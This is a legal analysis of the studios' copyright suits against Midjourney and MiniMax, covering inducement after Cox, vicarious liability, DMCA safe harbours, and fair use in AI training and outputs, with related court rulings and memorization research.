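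The chipmaker NVIDIA also supplies software for building language models. A group of authors allege that it came with scripts that automatically downloaded The Pile, a large text collection that included pirated copies of their books. In April NVIDIA (2026) told the court that *Cox* required "affirmative, outward-facing promotion of the product as a tool for infringement", and that nobody had alleged any. The judge disagreed on 5 May. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he held that advertising is only one example of inducement, and that distributing the scripts could be another. He also found it plausible that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement. The ruling depended on the scripts, and Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) point out that the authors did not challenge the wider software package, which has many lawful uses.

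The studios can use the ruling to argue that Midjourney might have induced infringement without running any adverts. The authors also separated an infringing feature from the rest of the product, which the studios will find harder to do. Midjourney has no separate script for drawing Yoda, and uses the same model, with the same parameters, to draw the dog in a hat.

In the Meta case, two producers of adult films accuse the company of downloading 2,396 of their films through BitTorrent between 2018 and 2025 to train AI models. Meta suggested that employees or visitors might have been downloading the films for themselves. Judge Eumi Lee rejected that explanation at this stage of the case in the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 11 June 2026). She noted that connections linked to Meta had downloaded pornography, cartoons and sitcoms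 with the same word in their titles on the same day, which suggested that an algorithm was involved.

Judge Lee held that the alleged algorithm and the private cloud servers that Meta had set up for downloading were enough under *Cox*, though just providing employees with servers and internet connections would not have been. She slightly blurs the two kinds of proof by describing these tools as "tailored to infringe" but treating them as inducement. Her reasoning concerns a company directing its own staff, so it is of little help to the studios where subscribers choose their own prompts.

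The dispute between OpenAI and the New York Times is closer to the studios' situation, because the newspaper's contributory infringement claim was about what ChatGPT's users generate. In June, the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *New York Times’ contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court’s standard* (2026) that OpenAI had asked for judgment on that claim, arguing that it rested on the old test of knowledge and material contribution. Within two weeks, the blog reported in *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) that the newspaper had dropped the claim.

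OpenAI got the contributory infringement claim dismissed without a ruling on its merits. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) explains that the judge denied the motion as moot because the plaintiffs had already agreed to give up the claim. He dismissed it with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. He also refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints so late. The plaintiffs' concession does not bind other judges, but it suggests that the newspapers' lawyers saw little chance of saving the old theory.

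An earlier ruling for visual artists may also be less useful to plaintiffs now. In 2024, Judge William Orrick found it plausible that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, "was created to facilitate that infringement by design", according to Manatt's *Artists’ Amended Complaint Against Generative AI Companies Passes Key Hurdles*. After *Cox*, a plaintiff who relies on a product's design must show either that the product has no substantial lawful use or that the design is part of a deliberate effort to encourage infringement. Training on many copyrighted pictures does not obviously show either.

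### Midjourney's motion

In July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt for judgment on the contributory infringement claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* described this as following OpenAI's strategy. The studios decided to contest the request, unlike the newspapers.

The request is a motion for judgment on the pleadings, which a defendant can make after answering the complaint. The judge applies much the same test as on a motion to dismiss. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) summarizes Midjourney as arguing that there is "no evidence" that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. At this stage, though, the studios need only adequate allegations, and they allege that Midjourney displays their characters on its Explore page. Midjourney's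 better argument is that displaying a picture isn't the same as encouraging someone to make another.

The studios filed their opposition in August. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, they argued that Midjourney had misread *Cox*, which still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. They also said that their complaints were "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent and that the motion did not address vicarious infringement, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026).

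Midjourney replied on or shortly before 25 August. MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney argued the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement. Midjourney said the studios had offered only conclusory allegations, unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties for whom it was not responsible. These third parties probably include the Reddit users who posted pictures of Shrek and Elsa and sometimes shared their prompts. Midjourney seems right that it is not responsible for them, unless the studios can show that it paid or directed them.

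The motion was still pending before Judge Kronstadt in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (17 October 2026).

If Midjourney wins, the studios may ask to amend their complaints. Disney, Universal and Midjourney agreed in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* that the deadline for amendments should be 26 January 2026, two months before *Cox*. If the judge adopted that deadline, the studios would need to show good cause for a later amendment, which the newspapers failed to do. The studios could argue that they had no reason to plead specific acts of encouragement until *Cox* made them essential, but they would also have to explain why they had waited since March.

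### Adverts for Hailuo AI and galleries at Midjourney

Judge Blumenfeld ruled against MiniMax two months after *Cox*, so his ruling is the closest guide to how the new test applies to an image generator. He found the contributory claim plausible because the defendants had advertised Hailuo AI with the studios' characters, which Loeb & Loeb call "targeted advertising". One of the ads, a paid partnership post, also showed viewers how to make a clip with those characters.

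The studios' evidence against Midjourney is less direct. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* summarizes their allegation that Midjourney publicly uses many pictures of their characters to attract new customers and persuade existing ones to upgrade. The main example is the Explore page, where visitors find Iron Man by searching for him, whereas MiniMax's adverts showed him to people who had not asked to see him.

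Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a ruling that helps Midjourney on this point. Publishers of Eminem's songs had sued Meta over the music libraries and video tools on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A federal court in Michigan dismissed the contributory infringement claim, partly because encouraging people to use a feature with substantial lawful uses does not amount to encouraging them to infringe. Midjourney can make the same argument about inviting users to browse its gallery or animate a picture. However, the decision does not bind Judge Kronstadt, and Meta's tools, unlike Midjourney's, did not generate images.

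The studios' best evidence of a specific act, rather than only a failure to act, may be Midjourney's decision to let subscribers animate pictures it had previously blocked and to announce "fewer blocked jobs". If the studios can show that subscribers took the announcement to mean they could now animate Batman, it starts to resemble encouragement. But the law did not require the block in the first place, and if trying a filter and dropping it were legally riskier than never trying one, companies would have a reason not to experiment.

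Disney and Universal sued a week before Midjourney launched its video tool, so unless they have since amended their complaint, only Warner Bros. Discovery has pleaded that Midjourney lifted the block. The suits are now consolidated, but Judge Kronstadt still has to consider each complaint separately and could in principle reach different results for the two sets of plaintiffs.

Judge Kronstadt could also rule for Midjourney without contradicting Judge Blumenfeld. Under *Cox*, intent depends on what each company did, and MiniMax's sponsored lesson in making Spider-Man is much better evidence of intent than Midjourney's searchable gallery. The rulings would be harder to reconcile if Judge Kronstadt held that showing characters to potential customers can never be inducement, because most of MiniMax's adverts did only that. Denying the motion would also be consistent with the MiniMax ruling,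 especially if he treated the Explore page as advertising. On the allegations described so far, Midjourney has the stronger argument on inducement, but not by enough to make the result safe to predict.

### Filters and the ability to stop users

The studios have a stronger claim of vicarious infringement, which doesn't require them to prove that either company wanted its users to infringe. The evidence about filters is more useful for this claim because it helps show whether the companies could have stopped the infringement.

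Disney and Universal say in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* that Midjourney blocked its service from animating some pictures of their characters for about two months, but has never tried to stop it from making the still pictures. Midjourney's use of this filter undercuts much of its objection that it cannot police its users.

The studios themselves say the filter caught only "some" of the pictures, and nobody has yet said how many lawful ones it blocked by mistake. The phrase "fewer blocked jobs", used to advertise the filter's removal, suggests that it did block some. But the test is whether a company can stop or limit the infringement, and even a filter that missed half the pictures of Darth Vader would limit it.

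The studios also allege that MiniMax screens Hailuo AI for other kinds of content but not for their characters. This is weaker evidence than a working character filter would be, because software that recognizes nudity may not recognize Buzz Lightyear. It does show that MiniMax can check material before a subscriber sees it. Since Hailuo AI's Prompt Optimizer already rewrites prompts by default, refusing those that contain "Buzz Lightyear" should not be very difficult technically. Catching a prompt that describes him without naming him would be harder, and MiniMax might have to examine the finished video.

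The judge dismissed the authors' vicarious liability claim against NVIDIA because the company controlled its own tools but had no way to stop customers from getting the books elsewhere. He allowed the authors to try again. Loeb & Loeb report that he contrasted NVIDIA with a company that keeps central control and can block users. Midjourney and MiniMax are much more like that company than like NVIDIA, because they run the service that receives subscribers' prompts and returns the results, and they can close subscribers' accounts.

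Midjourney's terms of service may help the studios here too. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports that Midjourney points to its terms, which forbid users to infringe others' intellectual property. This ban is some evidence that the company does not want infringement, although Cox had also sent warnings and suspended accounts. If the terms let Midjourney act against users who break the ban, they give it the legal right to stop those users, which is part of what the studios must prove.

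### Whether the characters attract customers

The financial element is more open to dispute. The studios have to show that infringement brings in money, for example because the characters are a "draw" for customers. In the Ninth Circuit, the draw need not be large compared with the company's total profits. In 1996 that court held that a flea market operator had a financial interest in its stallholders' sale of counterfeit recordings, because shoppers who came for them paid for admission, parking and snacks.

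Midjourney denies that it profits from the alleged infringement. It can point out that subscribers pay the same monthly fee whether or not they generate the studios' characters. A similar argument helped Cox, and also Meta in the Eminem case, where the court held that the publishers had not connected their songs to Meta's revenue from advertising and subscriptions. The vast majority of Midjourney's pictures may have nothing to do with the studios, but the company could still be profiting from infringement if even a modest number of people subscribe to generate the studios' superheroes.

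An internet subscriber pays the same monthly fee to download one song or a thousand. Midjourney and Hailuo AI limit what each plan covers, so a subscriber who makes a lot of Batman clips may have to pay for a larger plan. This links the infringement to revenue more closely than in *Cox*, but it does not prove that the subscriber would have left if the service had blocked Batman.

Judge Lee's order in the Meta case offers the studios another argument. She compared AI training to Napster, an early music-sharing service that attracted more users as its collection of songs grew. A larger and better collection of training material makes a model more capable, which attracts customers. The producers in that case had alleged that their films offered particular advantages for training. The studios can say the same about theirs, and a model's skill at drawing Iron Man is easier for a customer to notice.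 She also rejected a simpler theory, that a company profits in the relevant sense by avoiding licence fees.

The studios' best evidence would be the companies' own records, such as surveys, marketing plans or figures showing that people subscribed after searching for a character. MiniMax's adverts are already useful, because a company normally puts Spider-Man in an advert only if it expects him to attract people.

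### Takedown notices and the safe harbour

Midjourney also relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's safe harbours, which limit what a copyright owner can recover from an online service. The safe harbour that best fits Midjourney's public galleries covers material stored at a user's direction. To qualify, a service must promptly remove infringing material when it receives a proper notice or otherwise learns of it, have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. A service that qualifies does not have to pay damages for the stored material, even if it would otherwise be liable.

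This explains why Midjourney keeps pointing out that the studios never used its takedown procedure. Without web addresses, it can say it did not know which of its users' billion or more pictures infringed. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument from Zillow, which could not identify the photographs in question from the information it had received.

On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a judge in the same federal court in Los Angeles let a photographer proceed with all three of his copyright theories against Twitter. He had sent the company more than 100 takedown notices and alleged that it ignored them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit read the decision as meaning that *Cox* does not protect a company that deliberately ignores specific infringements. That is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge and too little action are not enough, so the ruling may not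 last. If it does, Midjourney can try to distinguish it by stressing that the studios' letters were about characters, not particular pictures.

The studios reply that Midjourney is trying to blame subscribers for its own conduct. They say the company made and displayed the pictures itself, rather than storing pictures that subscribers had uploaded, and continued after the studios objected. If a court agrees, the safe harbour for stored material will not cover making the pictures. It plainly does not cover the copying that Midjourney did for training. It might still cover the later storage of a picture in a subscriber's gallery, since the subscriber can choose to keep or delete it.

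The Explore page is a harder case. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit considered a celebrity gossip community on the blogging site LiveJournal, where moderators reviewed users' posts before publishing them. It held that LiveJournal could lose the safe harbour if the moderators were acting for the company, because the posts might then not have been published at the users' direction. Midjourney would face the same objection if its employees choose what appears on the page, but would have a better claim to protection if software publishes everything subscribers have left public.

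The safe harbour is also unlikely to protect a company that has induced infringement. The Ninth Circuit denied it to Fung in *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung*, and Justice Sotomayor remarked in *Cox* that Congress had not designed it for companies that promote their services to infringers. Midjourney may hardly need it against the contributory claim, because *Cox* already protects a service that merely knows about infringement, and under the statute, failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against a company's other defences. The safe harbour would help Midjourney more on the vicarious claim, but the studios will use the filter and the subscription fees to argue that Midjourney had control and profited, which could also disqualify it from the safe harbour. The Ninth Circuit requires somewhat more control to deny the safe harbour than to find vicarious liability, so Midjourney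 could lose on liability and still keep the protection for pictures it only stores.

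## Fair use in training and in outputs

Users play no part in a company's copying of films to train a model, so the company cannot shift responsibility for those copies to them. Midjourney therefore relies on fair use, both for the images it trained on and for some of the pictures its users make. As the defendant, it must prove this defence. Judges often decide fair use before trial because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that it is ultimately a question of law, though a jury may have to resolve disputed facts first.

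### The four factors applied to films

Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, a court weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. The court does not decide by counting how many factors favour each side, and purpose and market effect usually matter most.

To assess the purpose of a use, courts ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new and serves a different end from the original. A commercial use needs a bigger difference. The Supreme Court tightened this test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had based a silkscreen of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation licensed the silkscreen to a magazine for an issue about Prince. Goldsmith also licensed pictures of Prince to magazines. The Court held that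 the two pictures served much the same purpose when used in a magazine about Prince, and that Warhol's new style did not outweigh that.

A copy of *Shrek* used to train a model has a very different purpose from the film, since nobody watches the copy. But the company makes it in order to sell pictures, and some of those pictures show Shrek. The fair use decision depends heavily on whether the judge considers the training step alone or the service the training was for.

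The nature of the work favours the studios because copyright protects fiction and drawings more strongly than factual writing, but this factor rarely decides a case.

The amount copied is harder to assess. Some companies may download whole films, while others collect only stills, which make up a tiny fraction of a film's running time. But a single clear still can contain almost everything distinctive about how Shrek looks. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit excused an image search engine for copying whole photographs because it needed them to show people what it had found. Midjourney can similarly argue that a model needs whole images to learn from.

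The studios could claim three kinds of market harm: lost sales when customers use generated pictures instead of licensed ones, licence fees that AI companies did not pay for training, and competition with films generally from large amounts of cheap material. Courts disagree about the last two.

### Midjourney's argument for training

Midjourney calls its training "textbook fair use" in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report*. It argues that every state-of-the-art image model has to train on billions of publicly available images. It says this use is highly transformative because the model learns how language relates to images and objects, so that people can make new pictures. It also argues that the studios lost nothing, because no real or legally recognized market exists for the data such a model needs.

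In response to the first premise, the studios say that Midjourney copied their works without permission, no matter how many other pictures it also copied. "Publicly available" means only that someone put a picture online, and that person may have had no right to do so. Midjourney could also need billions of images without needing Disney's. Adobe says it trained its Firefly generator on licensed stock pictures and public-domain material, which suggests that a company can build a commercial model without scraping the whole internet. However, some of those stock pictures had come from AI generators. Midjourney could reply that a model trained this way would be worse, but fair use does not entitle a company to the best possible product.

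The second premise is much stronger for dogs than for Yoda. A model can learn what "dog" means from millions of unrelated photographs, and nobody owns what they have in common. But every picture from which it learns what "Yoda" means shows the same protected character, so learning the relation between word and image amounts to learning what Yoda looks like. The studios make this point more bluntly when they say that Midjourney trained its model to reproduce their works. That overstates what they can prove about the company's aims, but it describes the result for famous names quite well.

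On the third premise, the two sides define the market differently. Midjourney defines it as a market in billions of images, which no one could realistically license one by one. The studios can define it as the market for their own catalogues, where a buyer would need only a few agreements. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, argues in a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Its examples include Amazon's deal with the New York Times, Getty Images' deal with the search company Perplexity, and Stability AI's deal with Universal Music Group (a separate company from the film studio). These deals mostly cover news, music and stock pictures, so they are weaker evidence about feature films.

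Midjourney also says it has reason to believe the studios themselves have built or used generative models trained on public material. It pleads "unclean hands", a doctrine under which a court can deny relief to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. Even if the accusation is true, it would not make Midjourney's training transformative, but it might embarrass the studios if their own staff had argued that such training was lawful.

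### The two rulings about books

Two judges in San Francisco issued the first fair use rulings on generative AI in June 2025, two days apart. Both ruled for the AI company on training, but their reasons differ in ways that matter to the studios' lawsuits.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million others from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup treated training and the building of a permanent library as separate uses. He considered training extremely transformative and ruled it fair use, comparing the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce too many rival books. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but that building the pirated library was not. Techdirt's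 *Judge Alsup* (2025) welcomed the decision as nuanced.

The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public, and Judge Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. The studios allege that the image and video generators do give users infringing outputs.

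Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Like Alsup, he found the training highly transformative, and the evidence showed that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of their books, even when an expert tried to extract more. But he rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because an AI company, unlike a teacher, can help produce endless competing books at almost no cost.

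Chhabria called this kind of harm market dilution. He thought it would often defeat fair use, even where no output copies a particular book. Meta won because the authors had offered no real evidence of it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) rightly stresses that each decision depended on the evidence before the judge.

A studio might find dilution easier to argue against MiniMax than against Midjourney, since MiniMax advertised a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Dilution would be harder to prove, because people who make six-second clips may go on watching films, and Batman's audience is probably less at risk than the audience for stock footage.

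### The Westlaw appeal

The most important decision for the studios so far concerns legal summaries. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each with a question and several passages rated from great to irrelevant. The contractor based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service.

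Judge Stephanos Bibas first left most of the dispute for a jury, but in *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use was not a defence. *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, by Jenner & Block, which represents the studios, accurately described this as the first conclusion by a US court on fair use and AI training data.

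On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. Ross had conceded at the June hearing that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

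Ross argued that no customer ever saw a headnote. The court answered that training was an intermediate step towards a competing research service, and it called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). The judges considered the product as well as the training, as *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) also observes. If a Los Angeles judge did the same, Midjourney could no longer win on the purpose factor of fair use just by pointing out that users never see the training copies.

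*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists three differences between Ross and the generative AI suits. Ross's system was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed directly with Westlaw. The studios' case is stronger on creativity, because a film deserves more protection than a headnote, but somewhat weaker on competition, because Midjourney doesn't sell films. Generation could help either side, because Midjourney can make both a new landscape and another image of Shrek, while Ross's system could neither make anything new nor copy anything in Westlaw's headnotes.

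Lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the *Thomson Reuters* decision in the pending AI suits almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, although the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, argues the point in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Even if this is right about headnotes, it would not help Midjourney, because an idea such as a small, wise alien can be drawn in many ways.

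### Getty Images, the Copyright Office and what binds Los Angeles

Getty Images' American suit against Stability AI is closer in subject to the studios' cases. Getty says the company trained Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs without permission. AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026) reports that in April Judge Trina Thompson in San Francisco let the suit proceed, except for a claim about copyright management information, such as credits and watermarks, which she allowed Getty to refile. She did not decide whether the training was fair use.

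Getty's English case went further but helps less with fair use, which does not exist in English law. In November 2025 the High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model does not store them. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal. Also in November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics. It took nearly the opposite view of memorized text, treating lyrics that a model could reproduce as copies inside the model. That reasoning would better support the studios' claim that a finished model "embodies" their works.

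The US Copyright Office concluded in a pre-publication report in May 2025 that only some training is fair use. Noncommercial research that does not reproduce works in its outputs would probably qualify. Commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing expressive content, especially after illegal access, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". The Office accepted lost licensing and market dilution as possible harms, and it thought that effective safeguards on outputs would help a company's defence. Midjourney experimented only briefly with blocking some animations, which looks weak by that standard.

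| Decision | Kind of AI | Result on training | Force in a Los Angeles federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, San Francisco trial court, June 2025 | Language model | Fair use; the pirated library was not | Persuasive only |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, San Francisco trial court, June 2025 | Language model | Fair use on the evidence presented | Persuasive only |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Legal search, not generative | Not fair use | Persuasive only |
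| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, San Francisco trial court, April 2026 | Image generator | Not decided | Persuasive only |
| Copyright Office report, May 2025 | Generative AI in general | Depends on the use | Persuasive only |

Judges Kronstadt and Blumenfeld must follow the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on whether AI training is fair use, so the judges will have to reason from its decisions on search engines, video games and parodies. Third Circuit decisions do not bind them, though an appellate decision carries more weight than a trial court's.

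On 5 November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the fair use question as unsettled. In New York, newspapers and authors suing OpenAI are contesting its motions for summary judgment, and the decision could be the next important ruling on language models. The image cases among the 139 listed at the end of August in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* include Getty's suit, the visual artists' suit before Judge Orrick, and another suit against Midjourney, by EVOX Productions. The EVOX suit is also before Judge Kronstadt, so he may have to apply whatever he decides about training to two quite different collections of pictures.

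### How often models reproduce pictures and characters

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured how often Stable Diffusion produces near-exact copies of its training pictures. They generated 500 images for each of 350,000 captions from the most heavily duplicated pictures in the training set. Automatic comparison found 94 near-exact copies, or about one for every 3,700 captions, and manual inspection raised the total to 109. Because they chose the pictures most likely to be copied, the rate for an ordinary picture was presumably much lower.

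AI companies can cite this as evidence that their models mostly learn from images instead of storing them. A 2025 study by Tony Bonnaire and colleagues helps explain why. They trained small diffusion models on different numbers of face photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and checked the output during training. The models began producing good new faces at about the same point regardless of how many photographs they were trained on. They began copying individual photographs later, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of photographs. A company that trains on billions of pictures therefore has good reason to expect little copying of any one of them. However, commercial models are far larger than those in the experiment, and popular pictures appear many times in their training data.

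The studios' claim doesn't depend on that kind of copying. A model trained on thousands of different pictures of Yoda can draw him in a pose that appears in none of them, and the result may still infringe. In 2024 Sahil Verma and colleagues estimated that a model needs roughly 200 to 600 pictures to recognizably imitate a person's face or an artist's style. They did not test film characters, but the best-known ones surely appear online far more often than that.

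In work they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, Luxi He and colleagues asked several image models and a video model for 50 popular characters from various studios and countries, with and without using the characters' names. Another AI model judged whether each character had appeared. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. The researchers also found that rewriting the user's prompt, as OpenAI's image generator did, was not enough by itself to prevent this, but worked better together with a list of things the model should avoid drawing.

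This independently supports the studios' point that users can get a character without naming it. It doesn't show how often that happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately searched for words that would trigger the characters. They also tested older models than those Midjourney and MiniMax sell now.

Researchers tried to remove memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion by disabling the parts of the network that seemed responsible. In 2025, Antoni Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that small changes to the numerical form of the prompt could bring the pictures back, so the information was evidently still in the parameters. Even so, a court deciding whether the parameters count as a "copy" could reasonably treat a memorized photograph differently from a character the model can draw in any pose.

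### Why character outputs may weaken the defence of training

Midjourney's best binding precedent on training is probably *Sega v. Accolade*, the 1992 case in which the Ninth Circuit excused copying at an intermediate stage. Accolade copied Sega's game code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court found this fair because Accolade needed to reach functional information that copyright did not protect and went on to sell its own games. Midjourney can argue that it, too, copied pictures only to learn facts about them.

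The comparison to Sega v. Accolade is weaker when a model outputs a protected character such as Darth Vader, because Accolade did not sell Sega's games. The Copyright Alliance also argues that courts should not extend the reverse-engineering cases to generative AI, and its argument is strong where a model's outputs contain protected expression.

Outputs affect the amount factor too. In his 2025 ruling, Bibas weighed this factor in Ross's favour because Ross's customers never saw the headnotes. Frankfurt Kurnit quote his reasoning that the factor depends on how much the use makes "accessible to a public". By that reasoning, a company that trains on whole films but shows users nothing protected has a decent argument. But Midjourney shows users the protected parts of the characters, and puts some of the results on its Explore page.

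Fair use also depends on how the copying affects the market for the original work. If someone uses a Midjourney image of Elsa for a party invitation instead of buying an invitation from Disney, the image replaces a licensed product. Training made that image possible, so the studios will argue that the lost sale weighs against fair use for both the training and the output.

Midjourney can reasonably answer that most of its users' pictures have nothing to do with the studios. A judge could therefore hold the training fair and deal with the infringing outputs separately, without condemning the whole model for a small share of its uses. But if only one in a thousand of Midjourney's billion images showed a studio's character, there would still be a million of them. The company's case would be better if it had tried hard to prevent such images, because it could then say, as Anthropic could in *Bartz*,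 that the model learned from protected works and the public got something else.

### Pirated sources

How a company obtained its copies can matter even if training on them would otherwise be fair use. Alsup approved of Anthropic's training but refused to excuse its pirated library, and Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that the settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The settlement sets no precedent, but it shows that pirating training data can be expensive.

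Chhabria, by contrast, did not treat the download as wholly separate from the training that followed, because Meta had downloaded the books in order to train on them. He still thought piracy could be relevant, for example if the downloads had helped keep the pirate sites going. The Copyright Alliance wants piracy to weigh heavily whenever a company knew the source was illegal. But the Supreme Court said in 2021 that it doubted bad faith has any place in fair use.

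The source of the training material matters more for MiniMax, which the studios suspect of using pirate sources, than it does at present for Midjourney. A film downloaded from a pirate library differs from a picture scraped from a fan site, even if neither was used with permission, and both differ from a trailer that a studio posted itself. The studios would need evidence of particular sources to make this argument, because a generator's ability to produce a good picture of Batman does not show that its training data came from a pirate site.

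Unlike scanned books, films on discs and streaming services are encrypted, and breaking that encryption can violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act even if the later copying is fair use. When Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, they included a similar claim about technical barriers on their websites. The studios have pleaded only infringement against Midjourney and MiniMax, but records of how either company obtained full-length films might give them reason to add a circumvention claim.

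### Whether a lost licence fee is harm

It is circular to decide that training was unfair by counting a lost licence fee as market harm. If Midjourney could have paid Disney $50 million for permission to train on its films, Disney lost that money only if the training was not fair use. A judge who counts the missing fee as harm has therefore assumed that the training was unfair. Every successful fair-use defence leaves someone without a fee, so if courts counted these fees, the market factor would always favour the copyright owner.

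To decide which lost licence fees count as market harm, courts usually turn to *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about oil company scientists who photocopied journal articles. The federal appeals court in New York counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying licences met that test because publishers already had an organization that sold them. The Ninth Circuit has used similar language. The test reduces the risk of circular reasoning but doesn't remove it. People buy licences partly because they fear being sued, so a market can grow out of the same legal uncertainty that the court is trying to resolve.

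Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost license fees for AI training as market harm. Chhabria reasoned that fees for a transformative use never count, because counting them would be circular. The Third Circuit did count them against Ross, even though Thomson Reuters had refused to give Ross a license. Mills quotes the court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing", and Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes.

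The court weighed the licensing market together with Ross's direct competition and a use it considered barely transformative. It did not rule that training can never be fair where a licensing market exists or is emerging, though some accounts, including Mills, read the decision that way.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Chhabria considered a lost fee irrelevant if the use is transformative, and he had found Meta's use highly transformative, while the Third Circuit had found almost nothing transformative in Ross's. So if Judge Kronstadt accepts Midjourney's account of what training is for, he may reject the licensing argument at the outset. If he decides that Midjourney trained in order to sell pictures like the studios' own, he can count the lost fees without circular reasoning, because he has a separate reason to think the use unfair.

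The studios' dealings with AI companies, including licence offers to some of them, will help them show that buyers exist. But permission to generate Darth Vader on a supervised service does not include permission to train on *Star Wars*, and a market for one does not establish a market for the other.

A judge who accepts the licensing argument might find it more persuasive for Midjourney's later models than for its first. Midjourney opened its service in 2022, when there was little sign of a market for training licences. The studios say it copied their works again for each major new model, including the one it released in April 2025, by which time news and picture companies were openly selling licences.

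### Parody, commentary and fan art

Midjourney also says that many pictures of famous characters are criticism, commentary or non-commercial fan art. This defence applies to the outputs and depends on the particular pictures.

Among AI outputs, parodies have the best chance of qualifying as fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a rap group's mocking version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use even though the group sold it. A parodist has to borrow enough of the original for people to recognize the target. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit accepted photographs of naked Barbie dolls threatened by kitchen appliances as a comment on Barbie and the ideals she stands for. A generated picture of Batman filling in an insurance form after wrecking another Batmobile could similarly parody Batman.

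The same court had been less forgiving in 1978, when it ruled on Disney's suit against the underground cartoonists. It accepted that they were parodying Disney's characters but held that they had copied more than the parody needed. That reasoning is a problem for photorealistic generators, which tend to render Batman in full detail, including the stitching on his suit, when a cartoonist could suggest him with a few lines.

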